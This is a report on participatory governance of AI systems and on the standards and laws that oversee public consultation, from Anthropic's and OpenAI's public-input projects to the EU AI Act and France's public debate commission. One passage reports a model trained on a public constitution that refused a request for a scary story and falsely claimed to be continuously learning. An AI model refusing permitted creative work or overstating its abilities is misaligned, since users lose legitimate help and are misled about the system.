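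The charity's dispatchers would see the 12 highest-ranked organisations and make the final choice. The researchers had not deployed the system when the paper came out. Other researchers have since taken up the idea of letting people's models vote. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests the Borda rule as one way to govern AI systems assembled from models that many people contribute, though its researchers ran their test systems centrally. Adding up points separately for each donation could let the same groups win every time. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026), which cites *WeBuildAI*, proposes a ranking rule for making a series of decisions proportionally.

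### A constitution that the public voted on

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with *Constitutional AI*, a method in which developers write a list of principles, known as a constitution, and a model uses them to judge which of two possible answers is better. Those judgements then help to train the model. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research and development lab, asked members of the public to supply the principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the project.

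A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region. Its tools did not allow a quota on race. Participants had to say that they had both discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. The team added this requirement because pilots without it attracted a lot of spam. They thought it would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But hearing of a product is much easier than both reading about it and discussing it, and even that figure leaves out about four in ten Americans. The sample is better described as Americans who were already talking about AI.

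Participants used a version of Polis and submitted 1,127 statements, which moderators reduced to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and irrelevant ones. The moderators counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because a constitution can't give a model the ability to report anything. Participants cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each, so the average participant voted on about one in seven of the remaining statements.

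The team ranked the statements by their Polis scores, which multiply together the support in each of the two opinion groups the software had found. They counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution, so they kept the 95 highest-scoring public statements, which put the cutoff at 0.723. They wanted the two documents to be similar so that the usual training would work and the resulting models would be comparable. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as 75 principles.

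The pass mark measured consensus, but the length of the company's own document determined its level. The mark was also strict, since with two groups a statement needed about 85% support in each (0.85² ≈ 0.72). Two statements were excluded even though most people voted for them. According to Democracy Technologies, 58% voted for and 27% against asking the AI to address historical injustices and systemic biases in its decisions, while 56% voted for and 25% against asking it to prioritise the needs of marginalised communities.

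Democracy Technologies attributes this to a clear divide between the two opinion groups. But a statement with 58% support in both groups would have scored only 0.34, less than half the pass mark, so these statements would have failed even if support had been equal in both groups. A strict rule makes sense for a constitution, since a developer can leave out a disputed principle and still have a working model. It would suit the repair project poorly, because the office has to rank the complaints even if no ranking has 85% support.

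The organisers wrote both of these statements and marked them as potentially controversial. The statements were among 21 examples that the team added at the start to show participants what to submit. Huang and colleagues think the examples probably had little effect on the final constitution, which is plausible given how many other statements there were. Still, participants might have found wording on discrimination that more people could accept. The final constitution does include a principle against racism and sexism, which combines one of the organisers' statements with two similar ones.

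The team trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half of the concepts in the two overlapped, but the public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for disabled people.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine |
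| Similarity to Americans' political opinions | 2–3 points lower for every political group | 2–3 points higher |

Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. The team suspects the public model matched political opinions less well because it declined more often to give an opinion.

Some of the models' answers also differed in ways that seem to follow from the principles:

- Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real. The other model declined to give a view.
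- Asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused, and the other one told a story. The public constitution includes the principle "Choose the response that is least scary."
- Asked whether it could learn new things, the public model said that it was continuously learning. The other model explained that its knowledge came from its initial training. The public constitution favours answers that show "learning from mistakes", but it also asks for truthfulness.

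The last two answers show a weakness of voting on principles one at a time. Someone who agrees that an AI shouldn't be scary may still want it to write a ghost story on request, and hardly anyone would want it to exaggerate its abilities to sound willing to learn. Participants could not say which principle should take priority when two conflicted. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

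There was one round of voting, and the published method has no step in which participants approve the finished constitution or try the model. Democracy Technologies reports that the Collective Intelligence Project took no money from AI developers and kept editorial control of the consultation. But people from both the Project and Anthropic turned the votes into principles, and Anthropic staff trained and tested the models. The team published the votes and its calculations, so outsiders can check the scores. The team had no direct way to measure whether the model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows a particular principle.

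The instructions told participants that the AI would be "widely used" and that they would play a part in decisions at a leading AI lab, so they could reasonably have expected their votes to affect a product. Anthropic trained a model on the results, as it had agreed to, but the model remained an experiment, and the public had no access to it during the period that Democracy Technologies covered.

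In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's new constitution*, which explains the reasons behind its principles. Anthropic does not appear to have announced any public vote on it. The 2023 project showed that a company can train a working model on principles from the public, but it did not give the public a lasting role in choosing them.

### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI has its own document on how its models should behave, the *Model Spec*. In June 2023, it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project when about 1,000 Americans proposed and ranked concerns about AI safety. In its reply, OpenAI supported public input but, as Democracy Technologies points out, listed no specific steps it had taken.

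OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later project that did lead to changes. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, and each participant reviewed between five and 20 of them. Participants ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their rankings, without reading the Model Spec. An AI model called the Model Spec Ranker ranked the same answers according to the Spec. On average, participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Disagreements centered on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

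The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Spec rather than public approval of the Spec itself. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training included data on human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. Its rankings might therefore match people's partly because it had already learned what people like. The figure also depends on which prompts OpenAI chose, and a set with more questions about sex and politics would probably have produced a lower one.

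OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, an AI model looked for patterns, drafted changes and tested whether they would bring the ranker closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and an AI model judged whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed some things the automated method missed, for example that participants would want a model to detect indirect signs of suicidal intent.

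The proposals then went to OpenAI's internal reviewers, who decided what to adopt. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) lists the main results:

| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience | Adopted | It clarified the existing rules |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular audiences | Not adopted | It could enable large-scale political targeting of individuals |
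| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | OpenAI wanted more research and product development |

OpenAI had good reason to be careful about tailored political content. A participant who compares four answers to one prompt can judge which is the most useful, but can't easily see what would happen if someone sent a million such messages. Experts and a longer discussion could have helped participants consider that risk. Instead, the company considered it on their behalf and did not ask afterward whether they accepted its reasons. OpenAI also says it did not check the final proposals with participants, so even the adopted change may not be quite what they wanted.

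No consensus rule bound OpenAI. However many participants disagreed with the Spec on a prompt, the company did not have to change it. OpenAI said that changes would be less likely at higher levels of its hierarchy of instructions, especially the "platform level", which covers the company's own rules, so participants had the least influence over the rules that matter most. This counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder, even though it led to a change.

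OpenAI's policy on erotica shows how hard it can be to trace the effect of a consultation. In October 2025, less than two months after OpenAI published its survey results, Fortune (2025) reported that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, was defending a plan to allow erotica for adults. Altman said that people should have a lot of freedom in how they use AI. Participants had wanted this outcome, but a company that had ignored the survey and only seen a market for erotica could have announced the same plan.

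OpenAI has continued to work on the method. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset that pairs disputed prompts with the criteria people used to judge the answers. Outsiders can use it to see why people preferred an answer, and to compare those reasons with what a model does. This makes the company's interpretation easier to challenge, but it doesn't give anyone the right to a reply. In its general account of the Model Spec, OpenAI says it is investing in collective alignment and similar work to help keep humanity in control of how people use AI and how it behaves, but a survey that the company can overrule cannot do much towards that.

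### Citizens who set the rule

Participants can have more control if they decide how the algorithm counts their views. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a process for dividing a budget among 30 proposed projects. The system is a voting algorithm, not a trained AI model, but the same approach could work for software that ranks repairs.

It builds on the *Method of Equal Shares*, which gives each voter an equal part of the budget and funds a project if its supporters can pay for it together. Suppose 100 tenants have €100,000 to spend, or €1,000 each. Thirty tenants in damp flats could pool their shares to buy €30,000 of ventilation, even if the other 70 wanted something else. If the tenants voted on how to spend the whole budget, the 70 could take all of it.

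*Komitee Equal Shares* has citizens both vote for the projects they prefer and evaluate projects against values they share. Before the algorithm runs, the participants decide together how much weight it should give to individual votes and to the shared values. Each participant reviews all 30 proposals before the workshop.

In the food project, participants also helped set the voting weights, but the researchers averaged their answers. Here the participants decide the balance as a group. Because they do so before the algorithm produces a result, it is harder for anyone to adjust the rule to favour a particular project. The organisers still choose the method, and control of the rule is worth little unless the funder has promised to follow the result. A housing office that copied the idea should make that promise in writing before the first meeting.

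### What the process owners kept

The table compares the three AI projects.

| | WeBuildAI | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's collective alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the participants? | The charity emailed its contacts, and researchers selected from the replies | The organisers set the criteria, and a survey company recruited | OpenAI |
| What counted as agreement? | No threshold, only the highest total in a weighted vote | A Polis score of at least 0.723 | No fixed rule |
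| What ended the process? | A planned series of sessions | One round of voting | One round of five to 20 prompts per person |
| Who checked it? | The researchers who ran it | The organisers, who published the votes | OpenAI, which published the data |
| What changed? | A tool that recommends recipients, not yet in use when the study came out | An experimental model | The Spec's wording on political content |
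| What could participants decide? | How their own models ranked recipients, and the groups' voting weights | Which statements passed, under the organisers' rule | Nothing directly |

In each project the process owner, or researchers working with it, decided whom to invite, what to ask and when to stop. The owner also decided whether to use the result. Participants had the most power in the food charity's project, where their preferences were used directly in the software's ranking, but a dispatcher could still overrule any recommendation.

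Participants also had less influence in projects that affected more people. The food project gave 23 people a vote in software for one charity. OpenAI's survey concerned products that hundreds of millions of people use, and its participants could only advise. That may be partly because a company has more to lose by sharing a decision about its main product, though three projects are too few to establish a pattern.

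Anthropic's and OpenAI's teams published their data, which lets outsiders find mistakes in the counting. But it does little to help outsiders account for people who never took part, such as the food charity's clients or Americans who had not been following AI. None of the three projects gave anyone outside the team the authority to rule that the sample was too narrow or that one round was not enough, and to require the project's owner to act.

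## What do existing standards and laws require?

If the housing office wanted a certificate for how it involved tenants, someone would have to decide whether the certificate means that the office followed a stated procedure, that participants influenced the tool, or that the finished tool is acceptable. None of these guarantees the others. The office could hold every required workshop and ignore what the tenants said. Tenants could rewrite the ranking and still get software that loses complaints sent by text message. A vendor could build a fair ranking without meeting any tenants.

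| What the certificate attests | Evidence an assessor would need | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The office followed the procedure | Invitations, attendance lists, minutes, published rules | The office ignored the participants |
| Participants had influence | The design before and after each round, with reasons for every rejected request | The participants were the wrong people, or their changes did harm |
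| The tool is acceptable | Tests on real complaints, broken down by group | Tenants had no say in the design or in what "acceptable" means |

Most existing standards and laws cover procedure, and a few newer schemes try to grade how much influence participants have. They generally let the process owner decide when participants have agreed and when to end the process.

### Standards for organisations

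Outside bodies can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work. The organisation must work out which "interested parties" are relevant to that system and which of their requirements it will address. It must also assess how its AI could affect people and society. The repair tool's vendor could probably get certified even if it listed only the housing office and the regulator and assumed that the office would pass on tenants' needs.

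Kim and colleagues group ISO/IEC 42001 with guidance that organisations mainly use internally. That seems right even though outside bodies issue the certificates, because those bodies mostly check whether the organisation manages its AI the way it has decided to.

Two companion standards came out in 2025. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on assessing an AI system's impact, including how to document who is affected. It contains only recommendations, so it isn't designed for certification. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements, such as auditor competence, for the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. This should make the certificates more reliable, but it doesn't give stakeholders a larger role.

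IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard from an engineers' association, is more useful for showing whether stakeholders influenced a design. The project team identifies direct and indirect stakeholders, then identifies their values by considering benefits, harms, virtues and duties. It ranks these values and turns them into design requirements. Suppose tenants say they are afraid to report faults because their landlord might find out. The team could record privacy as a value, require the tool to accept confidential reports, and link that requirement to a feature. An assessor could use these records to check whether the tenants' concern had affected the software. But the organisation still chooses the stakeholders and approves the ranking, and the standard doesn't require an external check.

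AccountAbility, a consultancy that also publishes standards, has a stakeholder engagement standard for any organisation, AA1000SES (2015). An organisation using the standard sets the purpose and scope, identifies the stakeholders, and then plans, carries out and reviews the engagement. It considers who depends on it and whom it has responsibilities towards, as well as who can influence it, so a landlord would count a tenant without heating even though the tenant has little power. Under a companion standard, outside assurance firms can check whether an organisation follows AccountAbility's principles, which include inclusivity and responsiveness.

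The non-profit ForHumanity writes criteria for independent audits of AI. Its draft *Identifying and Engaging with Stakeholders for an AI (AAA) System Project* treats any list of stakeholders made inside an organisation as incomplete and "always open". An auditor could easily check whether the list is kept open by asking when the organisation last added a group and who suggested it.

Under the same guidance, teams chart each stakeholder's power, interest, knowledge and support for the project to decide whom to prioritise. Like other rankings by power, this could place a tenant who had joined the open list near the bottom.

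### Schemes that try to assess influence

*Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and SocietyInside, is guidance for organisations that convene stakeholders. More than 300 people and groups contributed to it. Its three elements are a shared purpose, a trustworthy process and visible impact. Impact means that people's involvement contributes significantly to decisions, or changes the product or its governance to align with the public interest. This test of influence is loose, and convenors apply it to their own work.

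It also advises convenors to tell people before they join what they will not be able to change, which would be easy for an outsider to check. If the housing office had said that the launch date was fixed but the ranking criteria were open, an assessor could later compare that statement with what happened.

ECNL tried the framework in 2023–24 with Discord, a social media platform whose safety team was building models to detect abuse and harassment, with a focus on teenagers. ECNL credits much of the pilot's success to support from Discord's chief legal officer and a senior policy director, and to direct contact with the engineers. In a second pilot, Amsterdam planned public engagement for its "scan bikes", an image-recognition service for public spaces. The pilots show that organisations can use the framework when their managers want to, but voluntary guidance does little when managers are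 unwilling.

The Forum on Information and Democracy's *A Voluntary Certification Mechanism for Public Interest AI* (2024) proposes a label modelled on Fairtrade. A provider would first assess itself, and then an independent body would decide whether to certify it. That body would need accreditation under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for organisations that certify products, processes and services. The Forum suggests criteria on who takes part, at which stages and with how much decision-making power. But its summary of minimum criteria requires only that "meaningful" participatory processes and ways to give feedback exist, and most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as "meaningful".

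The Forum would leave safety and cybersecurity out of the label. It argues that good practice in these areas changes constantly, and that participatory development already ensures that safety decisions reflect the public interest. The second argument relies too heavily on participants, who are unlikely to notice that a stranger could download every complaint. The label could not show that a system is acceptable overall. It would also cover only systems that the public can use directly, so the repair tool, which caseworkers use, would probably not qualify.

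Kim and colleagues' method gives an outside assessor something more specific to grade. For stages such as formulating the problem and collecting data, it has four levels of stakeholder engagement:

| Level | What the team has done |
|---|---|
| Lagging | Engaged none of the relevant stakeholders |
| Basic | Engaged some of them and used some of their feedback |
| Intermediate | Engaged most of them and meaningfully used most of their "useful and valid" input |
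| Industry-leading | Engaged representatives of every relevant group, with easy ways for them to comment later |

The assessor chooses whom to interview, including members of affected communities. This is a check on the owner, because a tenant can tell the assessor whether anyone listened. But by then the team has already chosen who takes part in the design. Someone also has to judge which stakeholders are "relevant" and which input is "valid". The office could dismiss a request to abandon the tool as invalid and still reach the intermediate level.

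A separate row grades whether the team used stakeholders' input in the result, but it seems to contain a drafting mistake. All four levels describe input that "has not been incorporated", which, taken literally, gives the top grade to a team that used none of it. Kim and colleagues did not collect data on outcomes in their two pilots, which may be why nobody noticed the mistake.

The pilots covered a company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. The team interviewed 11 people, all of them leaders, designers, developers, deployers or end users. They interviewed nobody who needed housing, and one end user doubted that such people would understand the questions. Even so, the team used the method to find that the company had not adequately consulted the intended users at the start. A designer described the result as "building something that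 no one was asking for", and the company never deployed the tool.

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, measure influence by how much decision-making power an organisation has handed over. Their Democracy Levels would apply to the repair tool like this:

- **Level 0:** The office writes the ranking rule.
- **Level 1:** The tenants' panel makes recommendations, and the office interprets them as it likes.
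- **Level 2:** The panel writes a complete rule. It takes effect unless the office changes or vetoes it through a process, or on grounds, set beforehand.
- **Level 3:** The panel's rule is binding as long as it is legal and technically feasible.
- **Level 4:** A binding process starts automatically under agreed conditions, for example whenever the vendor retrains the model.
- **Level 5:** Democratic bodies also decide when and how such processes take place, with checks on one another's power.

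The top two levels cover who can start the process, which Arnstein's ladder mostly leaves out. An office that promises to obey its panel gives up little if it never has to call a meeting. Levels are also fairly easy to verify, because an assessor can read the promise and check whether the office kept it.

A certificate that gave only the level would be misleading, though, because a panel made up of one landlord's employees could have Level 3 power and still be unrepresentative. Ovadya and colleagues warn that binding decisions can be risky when participants are uninformed or unrepresentative. They therefore separately assess the quality of the process, the organisation's ability to carry out the decisions, and the public's trust in them.

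Ovadya and colleagues say Anthropic's public constitution informed the company's model development, which matches the definition of Level 1. They add that Anthropic has since used one clause from the project to train a deployed model. The public's votes therefore had some effect beyond the experimental model, but Anthropic decided which clause to use.

| Instrument | Who picks the stakeholders? | Test for consensus or for stopping | Do outsiders check? | What it could attest |
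|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation | Neither | Yes, if it seeks certification | Procedure |
| IEEE 7000 | The project team | Neither | Not required | Procedure, with some evidence of influence |
| AA1000SES | The organisation | Neither | Optional | Procedure |
| ForHumanity's guidance | The organisation, on an open list | The list never closes | Yes, in an audit | Procedure |
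| ECNL and SocietyInside | The convenor | Neither among its three elements | Not required | Procedure, with a loose test of influence |
| Forum on Information and Democracy | The provider, subject to criteria | Neither among its minimum criteria | Yes | Procedure, perhaps influence |
| Kim and colleagues | The project team | Neither | Yes | Procedure, influence and parts of acceptability |
| Ovadya and colleagues | Usually a lottery, within a defined population | Left to each process | Possible | Influence |

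These schemes can be used in many settings because they don't specify how to decide when consensus is reached or when to stop. But a scheme could let each project choose its own consensus and stopping rules and require it to publish them before it starts. An assessor could then check whether the project followed them.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include some that determine who gets essential public services. It is debatable whether the repair tool is high-risk, because it determines how long tenants wait, not whether they are eligible. The discussion below assumes that it is.

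Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers to assess how most high-risk systems would affect fundamental rights. The assessment must describe how the organisation will use the system, which groups of people it is likely to affect, and how it could harm them. The housing office would therefore have to list the affected groups, but it could do so without consulting them.

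Recital 96 of the European Union's AI Act adds that, where appropriate, organisations "could involve relevant stakeholders", including representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties of their own, and "could" is weak even for a recital. The office has to send its results to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. The authority might notice that the neighbours are missing from the list, but would find it hard to penalise the office just for not inviting them.

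The office must update the assessment if it considers that something in the assessment has changed, so it also largely decides when to reassess. This works when the office starts using the tool in a new way, but not when the vendor retrains the model without telling the office.

In April 2025 ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, called for a requirement to engage stakeholders meaningfully throughout these assessments. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended Article 27 without adding one. It lets organisations refer to, or copy from, the assessment they have already made under data protection law. It also requires the EU's AI Office to produce a questionnaire, possibly with an automated tool, to simplify the task. A question such as "Which affected groups did you consult, and what did you change?" would at least make omissions visible,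 but the amended article does not require the AI Office to include one.

The European Union said it amended the AI Act partly because technical standards were late and compliance was more burdensome than it had expected. The amendments postponed the Act's main duties. According to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm White & Case, most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and the date for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices is 2 August 2028.

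Article 43 covers conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on sale. For most stand-alone high-risk systems outside biometrics, the provider does this check itself, and the 2026 amendments did not change that. The repair tool's vendor would therefore assess its own product. Article 95 includes stakeholders' participation in design only as a subject for voluntary codes of conduct, which a company may write for itself.

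### Data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) goes a little further. It requires an impact assessment when an organisation plans to use personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. Under Article 35(9), the organisation must, "where appropriate", seek the views of the people whose data it will use, or of their representatives. It can limit this consultation to protect commercial or public interests or the security of the data. European data protection authorities advise organisations to record their reasons if they decide not to seek these views or go against them.

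This is a qualified duty, and it leaves records that a regulator can examine. But it covers only people whose data the organisation uses, so it includes a tenant who reports a leak but may miss the neighbour below. The organisation also chooses whom to ask, and asking people counts only as consultation on Arnstein's ladder.

The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation when the AI amendments took effect in July 2026.

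### Participatory audits

In *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, a paper from Berlin's Weizenbaum Institute, Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025) call for outside audits that involve affected people. They note that the Commission can already extend outside assessment to more high-risk systems without a new law, and they urge the German government to press for this. They also recommend repeated audits after launch and a central register of the results.

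The paper's main evidence is that outsiders have exposed harms that internal checks did not detect or disclose. One example is Rotterdam's welfare-fraud system, which disproportionately targeted people on low incomes. Such cases show that self-assessment can fail badly, but not how often, because problems that a company finds and fixes early rarely make the news. Two of the paper's nine contributors work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a testing company, and that industry would gain from mandatory audits. This doesn't invalidate the argument, but any future cost estimates should come from outside that industry.

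In a *participatory audit*, affected people help examine the system. For example, tenants might test the repair tool with complaints in poor English and find that it ranks these complaints too low. This also differs from an audit of participation, in which an assessor examines how the office treated the tenants during the design. Berendt and colleagues propose pilots of participatory audits, which would mainly provide evidence about whether the tool is acceptable and would not show whether the office had ignored its panel a year earlier.

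Outside conformity assessment wouldn't reveal that either. It tests the provider's system against the Act's requirements, and Berendt and colleagues note that the Act does not explicitly require participation in risk management or in the rights assessment. If the Commission ordered outside assessment of the repair tool, the assessor could pass it without asking about the workshops. The law would have to require involving people before an assessor had to check for it.

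Someone would then have to define what the duty means in practice. CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, do this for much of the AI Act. A company that follows their standards, once the Commission has adopted them, is presumed to comply with the Act. Berendt and colleagues report that large international companies dominate the committees, while civil society groups often have only observer status and no vote. A standard on participation could therefore reflect the views of the organisations it was supposed to constrain. Berendt and colleagues recommend public funding and stronger procedural roles for civil society and academics.

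### The Council of Europe and Illinois

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024. Countries that join must adopt measures to manage AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must take into account, "where appropriate", the perspectives of relevant stakeholders, particularly people whose rights may be affected. The treaty binds governments, so individuals would depend on national law to rely on it.

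HUDERIA, the Council's method for assessing these risks, is more detailed. It has four parts: context analysis, stakeholder engagement, risk and impact assessment, and a plan to reduce the risks and impacts. The project team analyses who is affected and considers how its own members' backgrounds and positions might limit what they see. An office that did this honestly would probably notice, for example, that none of its managers had ever rented a damp flat. The team then sets objectives for the engagement and chooses a method. But HUDERIA is voluntary, and it relies on the team to identify its own blind spots.

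Morrison Foerster's July 2026 briefing, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes Illinois's new law as the first in the United States to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The law resembles those in New York and California that centre on published safety frameworks and incident reports. Auditors would probably examine participation only if a developer had committed to it in its own framework. The repair tool's vendor is far too small for the law to cover.

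### From stakeholders to rights-holders

Kaminski and Malgieri catalogue provisions like these in EU and American law, and others that legislators could add. They see a shift from protecting isolated individuals towards giving affected groups a role in governing data and AI. The European provisions above differ mainly in how much they let the process owner decide.

| Provision | Strength | Whom it covers |
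|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 95 | Voluntary | Stakeholders in general |
| AI Act, recital 96 | A suggestion | Affected groups, experts and civil society |
| Council of Europe treaty | A duty on governments, "where appropriate" | Relevant stakeholders, especially people whose rights may be affected |
| GDPR, Article 35(9) | A duty on the organisation, "where appropriate" | People whose data it uses |

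In each case, the organisation can usually decide initially whether involving people is appropriate. Kaminski and Malgieri argue that the law should treat affected people as *rights-holders*, not just stakeholders, and should recognise group rights to contest AI systems. As rights-holders, people could demand an answer from the organisation and take the matter further if they didn't get one, rather than only having their views taken into account.

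The case for *group* rights is particularly strong for AI. A tenant who waits three weeks for heating sees only a slow repair. The tenant would need records from the whole estate to show that the tool ranks complaints from there lower than similar ones elsewhere. A tenants' association with the right to obtain those records and contest the ranking could challenge the pattern without proving what went wrong for each tenant.

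Rights have some of the same drawbacks as vetoes, since someone would have to decide which groups hold them, and the landlords' association might use them to delay the tool. A right to contest a finished system also comes late, when changing the system is most expensive. The right to contest works better alongside a right to be heard during the design, with a deadline for objections and a regulator that can quickly dismiss weak ones.

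People also need help to use their rights. Berendt and colleagues welcome the AI Act's rules on complaints and redress, but warn that these provisions could remain a formality without accessible ways to use them. They recommend public funding for civil society organisations and ombudsperson offices that help affected people. For the repair project, that might mean paying for a lawyer and a data analyst whom the tenants' association could call on. The money should not come from a budget the housing office controls.

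## What happens where outside bodies already oversee participation?

European law mostly lets the housing office decide how to consult people about its repair tool. An energy company planning a nuclear reactor in France and a hospital testing a drug in the United States have less freedom, because an outside body oversees how each treats the people involved. The table compares five such arrangements.

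| Overseer | Who appoints it | Who pays it | When it acts | What it can refuse or stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France's guarantors | An independent commission | The commission | Before, during and after consultation | It can order a consultation but can't block the project |
| Emilia-Romagna's guarantor | The president of the regional assembly | The region | Mostly before | It can refuse a certificate, and with it a grant |
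| US research ethics boards | Usually the research institution | The institution, or a client's fees | Before and during research | It can refuse or halt a study |
| Forest Stewardship Council auditors | The forestry company, from an accredited list | The company | Before certification, then yearly | They can withhold or suspend a certificate |
| Oregon's review commission | Partly the governor | Donors | It runs the process | It chooses which ballot measures to review |

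### France: a guarantor for each project

The National Commission for Public Debate (CNDP, from its French initials) oversees public participation in projects and plans that affect the environment. It dates from a 1995 law and has been an independent authority since 2002. Anyone planning a project on a legal list of large ones, such as a new railway or reactor, must refer it to the commission before deciding whether to go ahead. The CNDP's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) describes what happens next:

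1. The commission orders either a public debate, which its own team runs for four to six months, or a consultation, which the project's owner runs for between 15 days and three months.
2. For a consultation, it names one or more *guarantors*. They prescribe how the public should take part and check that the owner's information is honest and clear.
3. The team or the guarantors publish an account of what people said.
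4. The owner makes the decision, but has to explain which of the public's views it accepts and why.
5. A guarantor follows the project until the formal public inquiry, so that people hear about later changes.

The commission has up to 25 members, including judges, politicians and representatives of environmental groups, unions and businesses. It keeps a list of 235 trained guarantors, checks each one for conflicts of interest before an appointment, and publishes their instructions. The owner pays for a debate's venues and publicity, but the commission pays the guarantors and the debate team from its own budget. In the repair project, the housing office would pay for the interpreters and the room but would not choose or pay the ombudsman.

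Guarantors start work early enough to affect who takes part. Before a 2025 consultation on capturing carbon dioxide from industry along the Rhône, they contacted about 40 people and organisations and held 24 interviews to find out what was in dispute. They also pressed for ways to reach people who rarely come to official meetings. The ombudsman in the repair project would do something similar with a draft list of affected groups.

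The commission treats a debate as an exchange of arguments, not a poll or a referendum, and doesn't try to establish whether people agree. It may not give an opinion on the project. These limits make its neutrality easier to defend, but they also mean a well-run debate can end with the project's owner doing exactly what it had planned.

It is hard to establish how often that happens. The CESE, an advisory council that represents French civil society, quotes the commission's figure that 58% of projects are substantially modified and improved after a public debate. But the commission is counting the results of its own work, and some project owners would have changed their plans anyway. The council also reports that citizens often see little real effect on decisions, while owners find the procedures long and expensive.

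The debate on two new reactors at Gravelines, on the north coast, shows why people might be sceptical. It ran from September 2024 to January 2025 and included 11 public meetings. Some participants said national legislation seemed to have settled the choice of nuclear power before the local consultation had finished. Two weeks before the debate opened, the CNDP had found that the energy company EDF and the French state had not responded adequately to an earlier debate on the whole reactor programme. The CNDP could publish that finding but could not require them to give a better response.

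The problem extends beyond the commission. In November 2026, the member of parliament Erwan Balanant delivered a report to the government on citizen participation in France generally. According to Vie publique's *Crise démocratique*, the report found that the link between participation and decisions was too often uncertain, late or invisible. Nearly six in ten French people thought their contributions did not count enough.

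The owners' complaint about cost is weaker for very large projects. The Gravelines debate cost about €1.62 million, of which the owners paid €1.47 million. The total was about 0.01% of the reactors' estimated price of €16.9 billion. At Fessenheim, a debate on a €400 million plant for recycling slightly radioactive metal had cost about €1.11 million by the end of 2025, or nearly 0.3% of the plant's price. These figures leave out the cost of delay, which may matter more to an owner. At these prices, a full debate would probably be far too expensive for something as small as the repair tool.

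### How a government can shrink an overseer

The commission can't take up a project on its own initiative, so its reach depends on the list of projects that owners must refer to it. The government can change much of that list by decree.

Data centres were never on the list of projects within the remit of France's national public debate commission (CNDP). But the largest ones need between 400 megawatts and a gigawatt of power, and connecting them can require a long underground line at 400,000 volts, which was on the list. French law treats the connection as part of the project, so the line could bring the data centre within the commission's remit too. In September 2025 the government proposed removing from the list all lines that don't run overhead. The CNDP's *Avis de la Commission nationale du débat public sur un projet* (2025) complained that nobody had told the commission about the plan,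 and suggested that it was probably meant to keep data centres out of the commission's remit.

The government went ahead with a decree on 2 March 2026, and most of it took effect on 1 May. *Justice environnementale* (Loureiro, Berger and Colin, 2026), a guide from an environmental campaign group, lists data centres among the projects that the decree excludes, but it would be more accurate to say that the decree closed the route by which they had been reaching the commission. The commission keeps any project it received before the change. On 1 April, it ordered a consultation on a data centre near Châteauroux and its grid connection, and named three guarantors (CNDP, *Communiqué de décisions*, 2026).

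Factories have faced similar pressure. The Ministère de la transition écologique's draft *Décret modifiant les catégories de projets soumis à la Commission nationale* (2024) would have taken industrial facilities off the list. The commission's report for 2025 still includes them, and in July 2026 the commission ordered a consultation on a factory for aircraft engine mounts, according to its *Communiqué de décisions 1er juillet 2026* (2026).

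During the debate on the 2026 budget, a right-wing group in the Assemblée nationale proposed abolishing the commission by removing its funding of nearly €4.3 million, arguing that it slowed down investment. Another amendment would have halved its budget. The commission was still operating in July 2026, but an overseer that has to defend its existence every autumn may be reluctant to make decisions that ministers dislike.

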